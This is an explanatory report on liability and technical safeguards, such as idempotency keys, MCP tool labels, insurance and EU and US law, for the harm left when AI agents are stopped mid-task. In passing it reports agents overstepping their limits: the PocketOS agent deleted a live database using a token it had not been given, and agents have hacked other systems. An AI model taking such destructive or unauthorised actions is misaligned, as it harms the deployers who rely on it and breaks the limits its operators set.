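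Under the clause quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026), customers would be "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of the AI features and the content those features produce. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026), citing an Adweek report, adds that advertisers would have been responsible for changes made by features that Meta switches on automatically. A Meta spokesperson told Adweek that advertisers could opt out of individual features.

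The clause never took effect. Meta planned to introduce the terms on 30 October, then postponed them to 20 November, but news of the pause came on 5 November, four days before Dickinson Wright's article. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) attributes the pause to press coverage and a letter from two US senators. The outcry it describes was about Meta collecting content from business websites to train AI, so the pause is weak evidence that customers would refuse to accept responsibility for an agent's mistakes.

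Meta's terms already put some of this responsibility on customers. Under terms dated May 2024, advertisers are solely responsible for deciding whether AI-generated advertising is correct and suitable before they use it. Meta's Business AI Terms, which were not among the four documents it paused, cover agents that answer customers on a company's behalf. National Law Review explains that these terms require the business to cover claims and legal fees arising from its use of the agent. They also exclude Meta's liability for lost profits and indirect losses, as far as the law allows. If an agent promised a refund that the business doesn't offer, the business might have to pay both the customer's claim and Meta's legal fees.

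### What companies tell investors

Companies might do more to prevent losses if they had to report them publicly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well US disclosure rules cover harm from AI. Companies registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator, must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved.

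The study sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the incident, the study checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

| Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

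Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the sorting. On 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human's (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The share of incidents never disclosed depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. It is 50% with 24 types, 42% with seven broad categories, and 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. A killed agent's duplicate charge would probably count as a system failure, so a company's filings may well mention that type of risk. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% of incidents led to a revision that mentioned them. An investor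 would learn little from such filings about whether a payment service accepts keys or a cloud provider delays deletions.

The study also omits companies that don't file with the SEC, which probably includes most small tool makers. Incident databases rarely record errors like a duplicate hotel booking. More specific disclosure may work better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

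Anthropic has given investors a more specific warning in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company acknowledged its agents could delete data or make financial transactions that are difficult to reverse. Anthropic also warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do. If a court refused to apply those caps, Anthropic could bear far more of the loss than its terms suggest, and would have a stronger financial reason to prevent the damage.

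## Technical standards, procurement and insurance

A framework developer who wanted 500 tool providers to accept idempotency keys would have to persuade each one, and each might put the key in a different place. A technical standard could set one rule for all of them. For agents, such a rule would fit naturally in MCP. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, calls MCP the "de facto standard" for communication between AI-driven services but warns that it does not directly enforce idempotency. That leaves enforcement to client software, whose developers may implement it badly or overlook it.

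### Four labels that may be false

MCP gives providers four yes-or-no labels for describing a tool.

| Label | What it claims | What a client should assume if it is missing | Use after a hard kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | The tool may change something | The framework can repeat an interrupted call |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite, as well as add | It may destroy something | The operator knows which calls to check first |
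| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same details is safe | Repeating it is unsafe | The framework can repeat an interrupted call |
| Open-world | The tool reaches outside systems | It does reach them | The operator knows that effects may lie beyond the deployer's control |

These defaults are the most cautious settings, so a client that ignores the labels treats every tool as potentially dangerous. A label can only relax the client's precautions, and a false label relaxes them as much as a true one.

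MCP's developers saw this problem when they designed the labels. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the developers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. But Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for programmers, says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

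The maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. If a label is useful only when it is true, they want the authorisation system, the transport (the rules for carrying messages) or the running software to enforce what it promises. By their own test, safe repetition needs a contract, which the idempotent label does not provide. The blog gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client can conclude from the label, but if the label is wrong about a payment tool, the retry charges the card again.

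The labels also omit much of what an operator needs to know after a kill, because none of them covers staging, expiry or compensation. The maintainers advise providers to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds something. A hotel booking, a card charge and an email all add something, so a client that warns only about destructive tools would not warn about any of them.

Providers can add their own fields to a tool's metadata, for example to name the tool that cancels a booking and to give the cancellation fee and deadline. The maintainers recommend trying out new ideas this way before proposing them for the standard. Other companies' clients will ignore fields they do not recognise, so for now this mainly helps organisations that run both the server and the client.

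### The missing key

MCP's contributors considered idempotency keys in late 2025 while designing Tasks, a feature for long-running work, but left them for a later proposal and assigned them to the transports working group. This history comes from a comment on *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a draft change to one of MCP's software development kits. The change would have added a field for an idempotency key to every tool call, so that a client could reuse the key after a timeout.

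The draft grew out of discussions in MCP's financial services channel. MarlzRana posted it on 24 March 2026, and another contributor closed it the same day because the kit cannot include a field that the specification lacks. The contributor added that nobody had yet filed the promised proposal. The contributor's comment carried an AI disclaimer, so its details call for some caution, but later documents are consistent with it.

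Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for the revision of 28 July 2026 lists no idempotency key, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 22 August does not mention one among its priorities. In late November, no proposal in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals had "idempotency" in its title. The index leaves out open drafts, so someone may have started such a proposal.

The next revision is due on 30 March 2027. Under the schedule published on the Model Context Protocol blog in November, a proposal normally has to be final two and a half months earlier, in mid-January. A key that misses that deadline would have to wait for the September revision.

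Part of the difficulty is that the groups most interested in the problem cannot change the Model Context Protocol themselves. The protocol's interest group for financial services can only bring gaps to a working group. The group that reviews the labels makes non-binding recommendations, and it can consider changes to how clients call tools only if they concern labels. A formal proposal needs a working group's sponsorship, and proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. For the transports group, the roadmap prioritizes caching and a single way of connecting local and remote servers.

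When someone writes the proposal, it will need to cover hard kills as well as timeouts. In *MCP Idempotency Demo*, which accompanied MarlzRana's draft, the client software generates a random key for each call and attaches it automatically. This works while the client is running, but a hard kill would erase the key. A better design would let the framework supply a key it has already saved.

In MCP's draft extension for file transfers, a server marks an input field as a file so that the client fills it in instead of the model. A server could mark a field as an idempotency key in the same way. The framework would then create, save and resend the key, and the model could not change it. Since extensions are optional, tool providers could adopt the feature gradually.

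The protection a key gives also depends on which layer of software creates it. Prerit Munjal, in slides for an MCP developers' conference, describes five layers that each retry on their own, and adds that "every layer believes some other layer is being careful". If each layer made up to three attempts for every request it received, one payment instruction could reach the payment service 3⁵ = 243 times. The service could recognise all 243 as the same payment if the top layer created the key and the others passed it down unchanged. A key created in a lower layer would protect only against repeats from the layers beneath it.

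### What the July revision changed for killed agents

Before July, a client that lost its connection to a remote server could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The new revision removed this feature, so a client whose connection breaks loses the request in progress and "MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID".

Read literally, that is an instruction to repeat a payment whenever the client's connection fails. The rule may only mean that any repeated request needs a new identifier. Either way, the server cannot use the identifier to recognise the repeat. The NSA guide, which predates the revision, suggests that MCP leaves idempotency to JSON-RPC, the message format it uses. But JSON-RPC's identifiers only match replies to requests and do not make a server refuse duplicates.

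The revision helps more when an operator stops an agent for good. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for remote connections, a server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation and should stop work "as soon as practical". A hard kill normally closes the agent's connections, so the server can quickly detect that no one is waiting for the result. Detection may take much longer if the agent's machine loses power.

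Cancelling a request does not undo work already done. If a server has already passed a charge to the bank when the connection closes, it may send nothing further about that request, so a restarted agent has to find the result some other way. For local servers, Model Context Protocol (2026) uses a separate cancellation message, which a client cannot send after a hard kill.

The revision also removed sessions, which used to link a client's requests. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client an identifier for it. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that each cart now needs an owner, a lifetime and a way to clean it up, because no session timeout will remove it. A tool provider therefore has to design the expiry itself, or abandoned carts and any stock they reserve may remain after a kill.

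The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement presents the change as a way to run many copies of a server without shared storage, since any copy can handle any request. Servers that use idempotency keys may still need shared storage. If one copy charges the card and a second receives the repeated request, the second needs a record of the keys the first has processed. The payment service can hold that record if it accepts keys. Otherwise, the copies need to store it somewhere they can all access.

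For long jobs, the separate Tasks extension provides a form of read-back. The server returns an identifier, which the client uses to check the job's status. A restarted agent can do the same if the framework saved the identifier. But the redesigned extension no longer includes the request for listing tasks, so an agent killed before the identifier arrived cannot find the job by listing tasks. With an idempotency key, the new agent could safely repeat its request and receive the existing job's identifier. According to an earlier 2026 roadmap on the Model Context Protocol blog, Tasks also lacked rules for retrying after a temporary failure and for how long to keep results.

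The revision is more useful for staging because a server can now reply to a request by asking for more information. The client then sends the request again with the answer. A hosting company could use this to hold a database deletion until someone other than the agent confirms it.

### What the IETF draft requires

The IETF draft on the Idempotency-Key header goes further than MCP on repeated requests. Jena and colleagues published its eighth revision on 22 October 2026. It is still a working group document and will expire on 25 April 2027 unless they replace it or the IETF approves it.

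IETF documents use "must" for absolute requirements and "should" for those that allow exceptions for good reason. The draft divides the duties as follows.

| Matter | Client, such as a framework | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Sending and honouring keys | Should send a unique key | Should enforce it |
| Reusing a key for a different request | Must not do this | Should reject the request |
| Repeating a completed request | Uses the same key | Should give a reply consistent with the completed request |
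| Repeating a request still in progress | Needs no correction before trying again | Should return a conflict error |
| Keeping keys | No rule on saving them across a crash | Must publish its expiry policy if keys expire, but may choose any period |

The draft would still let a service expire keys after 15 minutes, but it would require the service to publish that limit. The draft also has no rule on saving keys, which is more serious for hard kills because a framework could follow the whole draft and still lose every key when its process dies. The draft does not cover holds, refunds or cancellation.

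A shared header would save framework developers some work. Jena and colleagues list nine organisations or projects that use the proposed header name, including Stripe and Adyen, and ten that do the same job differently. PayPal calls its header PayPal-Request-Id, for example, and Square puts the key in the body of the request. The IETF has not verified these entries, and Jena and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. Most of the organisations deal with payments, so the list gives little evidence of whether hotels or cloud services would adopt the header.

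The draft also warns that attackers could guess weak keys and retrieve other customers' stored results. It suggests that services combine each key with information specific to the client. MCP's maintainers plan to give agents their own identities, but if a service combined the key with an identity that changed at every restart, it would treat a repeated payment as new. The service should instead use an identity that survives the restart, such as the deployer's account.

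Even a finished IETF standard would be voluntary. A hotel that ignored the header would not break any rule unless a contract, an insurer or a law required the hotel to support it. According to the draft, a client cannot assume that an unfamiliar server will respect a key.

### A purchasing requirement that buyers can test

A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. The NSA guide already advises organisations that audit code to apply their strictest review to MCP servers, and to keep logs that let them trace a sequence of actions across sessions. Reading the code may reveal that a framework never saves its keys. A buyer can also test how the framework, model and tools behave together by killing the agent, which doesn't require access to anyone's code.

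A requirement in plain words might read:

1. The supplier will run an agreed task in a test environment and stop the agent without warning at every agreed point.
2. If the supplier restarts the task, no action will take effect more often than the task required.
3. If the supplier abandons the task, every remaining effect will end within 24 hours or appear on a list assigned to a named person.
4. Within one hour, and without using the stopped agent, the buyer will be able to list every completed action and every request whose outcome is unknown.
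5. Reversing an abandoned task will cost no more than €100.
6. The supplier will repeat the test whenever the model, the framework or a tool changes.

The time and cost limits are examples. The tester counts failures from the services' own records, not from the agent's report. An effect is *duplicated* if it occurs more often than the task required. It is *orphaned* if it remains after the deadline and nobody is dealing with it. It is *unrecoverable* if nobody can reverse it, or find out whether it happened, within the agreed time and cost.

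For each of the four actions in the trip example, the tester can kill the agent at five points:

- before the framework saves its intent;
- after it saves the intent but before it sends the request;
- after it sends the request but before the service acts;
- after the service acts but before the reply arrives;
- after the reply arrives but before the framework saves it.

That makes 20 points, or 40 cases when each is tested with and without a restart. A small program between the framework and the tools can hold back requests and replies while the tester kills the agent. Some runs should include a commit that takes effect after the restart, and others should restart the task after its keys have expired.

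The number of runs depends on what the buyer wants to rule out. If ten runs of one case produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For all 40 cases, that means 2,360 runs, or about 79 hours of computer time at two minutes each, not counting the wait for holds to lapse. A framework that never saves its keys will fail almost every time at the relevant point, so ten runs would expose it. Running each case 59 times is useful for problems that depend on the model's choices or on exact timing.

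The records can also show which piece is missing, which matters when several companies supplied the system.

| What the tester finds | Likely cause | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Two charges from requests with the same key | The service ignored the key or had deleted it | Tool provider |
| Two charges from requests with different keys | The framework did not reuse the saved key | Framework developer |
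| Two charges from requests with no key | The tool accepts none, or the framework did not use it | Tool provider or framework developer |
| A seat still on hold after its deadline | The hold did not expire | Tool provider |
| A charge missing from the framework's log | The framework called the tool before saving its intent | Framework developer |
| An accurate list of leftovers that nobody acted on | No employee was responsible for it | Deployer |
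| A non-refundable room booked before the other steps | The model chose a risky order, or its instructions demanded it | Model developer or deployer |

A supplier may be unable to make an airline accept keys, but the contract can require it to list, for each tool, whether the tool accepts keys, how long it keeps them, how long a request may stay in progress, and how to cancel the result. If a tool fails the test, the supplier can replace it or require a person to approve each use, or the buyer can accept the risk in writing. The contract does not bind the airline, but it gives the supplier a reason to choose an airline with better safeguards.

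Killing an agent that is working correctly tests only some of the risks. The PocketOS agent deleted the database without being interrupted, so it could have passed the duplicate test. A buyer should add a test in which the agent has already made a mistake, such as booking the wrong week, and measure how much the deployer can reverse after stopping it. Any email already sent will count as unrecoverable, which gives the supplier a reason to hold messages until the end of the task.

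### Certifying each side separately

Testing every framework with every tool would soon become impractical, since 20 frameworks and 1,000 tools make 20,000 combinations. A certification scheme could instead test each framework against a reference service that drops replies, delays actions and records keys. It could test each tool with a reference client that repeats requests. This would take 1,020 tests for the same frameworks and tools.

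This arrangement needs a common tool contract that specifies where the reference client should put the key. MCP already has some of the procedures for establishing one. One of its accepted proposals requires a conformance test for every change to the core standard before the change becomes final. Its best-supported software kits must also have stable support for a new revision before the release date. If MCP adopted a key, the kits that many developers use would probably support it soon afterwards.

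But a kit can carry a key even if the hotel doesn't store that key together with the booking, so certifying the hotel's tool would require testing the booking service itself, including a crash after it makes the booking but before it replies. The combined system would also need its own shorter test, because neither reference test shows whether the deployer has assigned anyone to clean up.

Certificates can go out of date quickly. The NSA guide points out that a trusted MCP server can often change what it does without approval. A certificate should therefore name the version that passed, and a buyer should treat any other version as untested. A provider that updates its service every day will need an automated test, because a yearly inspection would cover only one of those versions.

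### What an insurer could change

Insurers could have a stronger incentive than individual deployers to fund safeguards because they combine many customers' losses. In the earlier illustration, a safeguard costs $200,000 and saves 500 deployers $2,000 each. An insurer that covered 150 of them and paid every loss in full would save $300,000, so it could pay the tool provider to build the safeguard and still save $100,000.

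That incentive can disappear if customers bear the first part of each loss. With a $1,500 deductible, the insurer would pay only $500 per deployer, so preventing duplicate hotel bookings would save it $75,000 across all 150 deployers. It would then have little reason to spend $200,000 on preventing them, although it might still want to prevent database deletions.

To set a price, the insurer has to estimate the expected yearly loss:

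expected loss = *N* × *k* × *h* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of tasks per year, *k* is the share that end in a hard kill, *h* is the share of those that do harm, and *c* is the average cost of a harmful kill. Suppose a deployer runs 10,000 tasks a year, 1% end in a hard kill, 50% of those do harm, and each harmful kill costs €120. The expected yearly loss is €6,000. If better safeguards reduce the harmful share to 10%, the expected loss falls to €1,200, and the insurer could lower the yearly premium by up to €4,800 without losing money on average.

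The purchasing test provides evidence about *h* and *c*, while *N* and *k* come from the deployer's logs. The insurer has to weight the test's 40 cases by how often they occur, because a task may spend several minutes waiting for the model and only a fraction of a second between a charge and its reply. A simple average would exaggerate the risk from those brief moments.

An insurer could make passing the test a condition of cover or charge less to deployers that pass. The condition is a stronger incentive, but it may leave a deployer without cover because the model's developer released an update and nobody repeated the test. A discount avoids this but is easier to ignore. In both cases the insurer contracts with the deployer, so a tool provider comes under pressure only if deployers can switch to another one.

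Expected loss also understates the danger of many claims at once. If a cloud outage kills agents at 1,000 insured companies, their frameworks may all restart together and resend payments to the same payment service. One missing safeguard could produce 1,000 claims in an afternoon, so even if every customer has a good record, an insurer has reason to ask which payment service each one uses.

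## Regulation and liability

An insurer that pays out for a thousand duplicate charges will usually try to recover the money from whoever is legally responsible for them. If the law holds nobody responsible, the insurer and its customers bear the loss. If the law holds the wrong party responsible, that party pays for something it could not have prevented, and the party that could have prevented it has no new reason to do so.

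### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the party that can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the loss. When an agent is hard-killed, which party could have prevented the loss most cheaply depends on what the agent left behind.

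| What the kill leaves | Precautions that would work | Cheapest preventer |
|---|---|---|
| A duplicated payment | The payment service honours idempotency keys and the framework saves them | The framework developer if the service already honours keys, and otherwise both together |
| An orphaned cloud machine | A time limit set when the agent starts the machine, or automatic shutdown of every customer's idle machines | The deployer, if the cloud provider offers time limits |
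| An unrecoverable deletion | A recovery period for all deletions, or a separate backup for each customer | The tool provider |

A cloud provider can't easily tell an abandoned machine from one that a customer is keeping ready, so a general shutdown rule would hurt some customers. A deployer that knows its task takes ten minutes can set a limit of an hour. For deletion, the provider is better placed to act. Extending Railway's 48-hour deletion delay to its API protected every customer, each of whom would otherwise have needed a backup at another company.

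A law that made deployers pay for all three losses would therefore reach the cheapest preventer only for the cloud machine.

### When two parties must both take care

Calabresi's rule is hard to apply to a duplicated payment if the service and the framework each have to supply half of the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that both sides can help prevent in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If one side spends *x* on precautions, the other spends *y*, and the expected loss is *L*(*x*, *y*), society does best by minimising:

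*x* + *y* + *L*(*x*, *y*)

A party that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to spend anything on preventing it. Shavell applies this reasoning to the person who causes an accident and the victim, but it also fits a payment service and a framework developer.

Suppose duplicate charges cost €1,000 a year. Supporting idempotency keys would cost the service €300, and saving them would cost the framework developer €200. Neither precaution works alone, but together they prevent the whole loss for €500.

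| Who pays for duplicates | Does the service support keys? | Does the framework save them? | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the deployer | No | No | €1,000 |
| Always the service | No, because keys would not work without the framework's help | No | €1,000 |
| The service and the framework developer equally, however careful they were | Only if it expects the framework to save keys | Only if it expects the service to support them | €500 or €1,000 |
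| Whichever of the two neglected its part, or both equally if both did | Yes | Yes | €500 |

The last rule works because being careful costs each party less than being careless, whatever the other does. If the framework developer is careful, a careless service pays €1,000. If both are careless, the service pays €500, which is still more than the €300 it would have spent on keys. The same holds for the framework developer, whose care costs €200.

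A service that always had to pay could instead offer the framework developer €200 to save keys. This would be worthwhile with one framework, but a service with hundreds of unfamiliar callers would struggle to negotiate with them all. The last rule avoids these negotiations, but a court has to determine which part was missing.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance but leaves other laws to decide who bears losses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, but that most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Agents that book trips and ordinary coding agents are in neither group, even if a coding agent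 can delete a company's database.

Employment is one of the eight areas. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, and an operator kills it after it has sent half the rejection emails. The table applies the Act's main provisions to this case. In the table, "system provider" means the organisation that develops the agent and supplies it, or puts it to use, under its own name.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it could mean for the hiring agent |
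|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | System provider | Automatic logging of events | A record of the emails sent |
| Article 14 | System provider | A way for people to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state" | No applicant left with an outcome that nobody can determine |
| Article 15 | System provider | Resilience to errors and faults, for instance through backup or fail-safe plans | Recovery after a crash as well as after a deliberate stop |
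| Article 25(4) | System provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on the information, access and help the system provider needs | Terms on how to check whether an email went out |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Trained people with authority to oversee the system, and at least six months' storage of the logs it controls | An employee who can stop the agent and follow up |

Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to requiring kill-safe actions, but the Act doesn't define a safe state. On a narrow reading, the hiring agent is safe once it stops sending emails. On a broader reading, the system provider must also deal with emails already on their way, because they can still harm applicants. The broader reading better fits the purpose of human oversight under Article 14, which is to reduce risks to people's health, safety and rights. No court has settled the point. Under either reading, a system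 provider could comply with an orderly shutdown procedure that wouldn't run if the machine lost power. Article 15 covers that case in more general terms.

Article 25(4) is the provision most likely to apply to a tool provider. It covers third parties that supply tools, services or components "used or integrated in" a high-risk system. A mail service that the system provider has built into its hiring agent probably qualifies. The case is much weaker for a hotel whose website the agent finds by itself while arranging an interview, because the hotel has supplied nothing to the system provider. If the hotel's booking software only follows fixed rules, it isn't an AI system, so the Act gives the hotel no duties of its own.

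Even a supplier that does qualify only has to agree terms on what the system provider needs in order to comply. The Act never mentions idempotency keys, but the agreement might cover them if the system provider can show that Article 14 or 15 requires them. Article 25(4) also exempts suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence, apart from suppliers of general-purpose AI models. Volunteers who publish open-source MCP servers therefore don't have to sign such an agreement. Without one, the system provider has to test the server itself or choose another.

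A deployer can take on the heavier duties by changing what a system is for. Under Article 25(1), a company that turns a general office agent into a tool for screening applicants becomes the system provider and has to meet Articles 12, 14 and 15. It may know less about the agent than the company that built it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen this knowledge gap, and that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve the problem of responsibility being spread across many parties.

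None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The Product Liability Directive and business losses

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate people for certain kinds of damage, even if it took reasonable care. The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a person harmed by a faulty agent might also have a claim against the developer of the model inside it. If the agent's manufacturer and the model developer are both liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from either.

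The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive still covers older products. Member states must adopt the new directive into national law by the same date. Claimants rely on that national law, so a member state that adopts it late can delay claims.

For killed agents, the list of losses covered matters more than the wide definition of a product. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data, not for purely financial loss.

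| Loss | Can a consumer claim? | Can a business claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A duplicated €400 payment | No, the loss is only financial | No |
| A €900 bill for an orphaned cloud machine | No, the loss is only financial | No |
| Deleted data | Yes, for losses that follow from it, unless the consumer can restore the data at no cost | No |

The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. A self-employed photographer whose agent deletes a folder of family pictures can claim compensation, but not if the photographer also used those pictures for work. The directive excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have used the new rules to recover the cost of its deleted database, even if it had been an EU company and the deletion had happened after the rules took effect.

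An ordinary web service is also hard to fit into the directive, which doesn't apply to services as such. It does cover a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation device, but only if the product's manufacturer connected the service or consented to the connection. A flight-booking service that an agent's maker builds in and advertises might meet this test, but a hotel's booking service that the agent finds during a task almost certainly would not. Even if a service met the test, its provider would owe nothing under the directive for a duplicate charge, because of the limits on what consumers can claim.

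National contract and negligence laws apply to the losses that the directive leaves out. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so the rules for businesses still differ between member states.

### Negligence and defective products in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules for AI companies. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that holding creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. But it is unclear whether American law would hold responsible the model's developer or the business using the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that nobody might be liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

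In a negligence claim, the person harmed must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists these elements in a report on a Washington discussion of AI agents, and notes that liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model.

American courts sometimes judge precautions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a hotel takes 20,000 bookings from agents each year, one in 1,000 is a harmful duplicate, and each duplicate costs €120. The expected annual loss is €2,400, so leaving out keys looks careless if supporting them would cost the hotel €1,500 a year. A hotel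 with a tenth of the bookings would have an expected loss of €240 and could reasonably do without them. Negligence law may therefore excuse the small providers that are least likely to offer safeguards voluntarily. The comparison would change if a booking company supplied keys for many small hotels.

The expected loss also depends on what a company could have known. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first AI company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could claim not to have known they could do this. Kajunju was discussing criminal hacking law, but foreseeability matters in negligence too. After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, a hosting company would struggle to argue that an agent deleting a live database was unforeseeable.

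A larger obstacle is that American courts often reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss, leaving the parties to rely on their contracts. Duplicate charges and cloud bills are purely financial losses, so the liability caps in those contracts matter more. Deleted data is less clear because courts have disagreed over whether it counts as damaged property.

It is also unclear what counts as a product under product liability law. Dickinson Wright notes that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of an AI chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The ruling supports treating an agent as a product, but it doesn't settle whether a hotel's booking service is one.

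Several authorities reject the defence that the agent acted alone. According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. In a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. A California law, AB 316, bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Forkast. They can still argue that somebody else was at fault, so a deployer sued over a duplicate charge could point to the payment service's lack of idempotency keys.

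### Correcting a mistaken order

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts that automated programs make without human review. Section 10 sometimes lets one side out of such a contract after a mistake.

An individual who makes an error when dealing with another party's automated system can cancel the resulting order if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. A confirmation page normally provides that opportunity, so section 10 gives sellers a reason to add one.

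This protection is poorly suited to agents. It covers only errors by individuals, so a company can't use it, and a consumer whose agent books a room twice may not count as having made the error. If a court treated the agent's error as its user's, hotels that take bookings through an API without a confirmation step would have a stronger reason to add one. But if the same agent completes the confirmation within a second, that step might satisfy the law without catching the mistake.

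Another part of section 10 could help businesses. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors, and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A contract could name idempotency keys as the procedure. If the framework resent a booking with the same key and the hotel made a second booking anyway, the deployer could refuse to pay for the second one. The rule would not help if the framework had resent the booking with a new key.

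Reed and colleagues mention a model law on automated contracting from the United Nations body for trade law. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Two identical bookings for the same guest and night, 90 seconds apart, might be enough to put a hotel on notice, but two identical gift card purchases would not be enough to alert a seller.

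Federal payment rules give consumers a more practical remedy for duplicate charges. Consumers generally have 60 days after receiving a statement to report an error on a bank account or credit card, and the bank or card issuer has to investigate. A charge that the payment service processed twice is a clear error. But if a restarted agent sent two separate orders, the bank may find that each charge matches an order. The consumer may also struggle to argue that the second charge was unauthorised after giving the agent the card details. These procedures are for consumers, so a company whose agent pays from a business account usually has to rely on its contract with the bank.

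The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) ban on unfair or deceptive practices might also apply to a tool provider that labels its payment tool safe to repeat when it is not. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the panel in Keith's report that the ban could apply to companies using AI.

### Bills and suits aimed at hacking

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill. It would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could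 also sue to block offenders.

The bill responds to a gap in the current hacking law. Johnson explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, which is difficult when nobody told the agent to break in. But most of the problems a killed agent leaves behind come from actions it was allowed to take. For example, if a company gives its agent a card and permission to book hotels, and the agent pays twice, the duplicate payment is not hacking.

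The PocketOS deletion comes closer, because the agent used a token it had not been given for the task. But the token belonged to PocketOS and gave valid access to the company's own account, so a court might not call the deletion hacking. PocketOS was both the operator and the victim, so only the rules for developers would have helped it much.

Other federal proposals differ in whom they would cover.

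| Proposal | Whom it would mainly affect | What it would do | Relevance to a killed agent's effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | AI developers | Make them liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Depends on which harms the final text covers |
| AI LEAD Act | AI companies | Classify AI systems as products | Could help with defective agents, but perhaps not with purely financial loss |
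| AI AGENT Act | Large online platforms and consumers' agents | Give authorised agents access to platforms and make them act in their users' interests | Could set conditions for some tool providers' interfaces |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies running covered AI systems | Require the technical ability to shut them down | Makes hard kills possible without dealing with what they leave |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations using agents, through federal standards | Direct a standards agency to write rules for secure use | The standards could include recovery after a kill |

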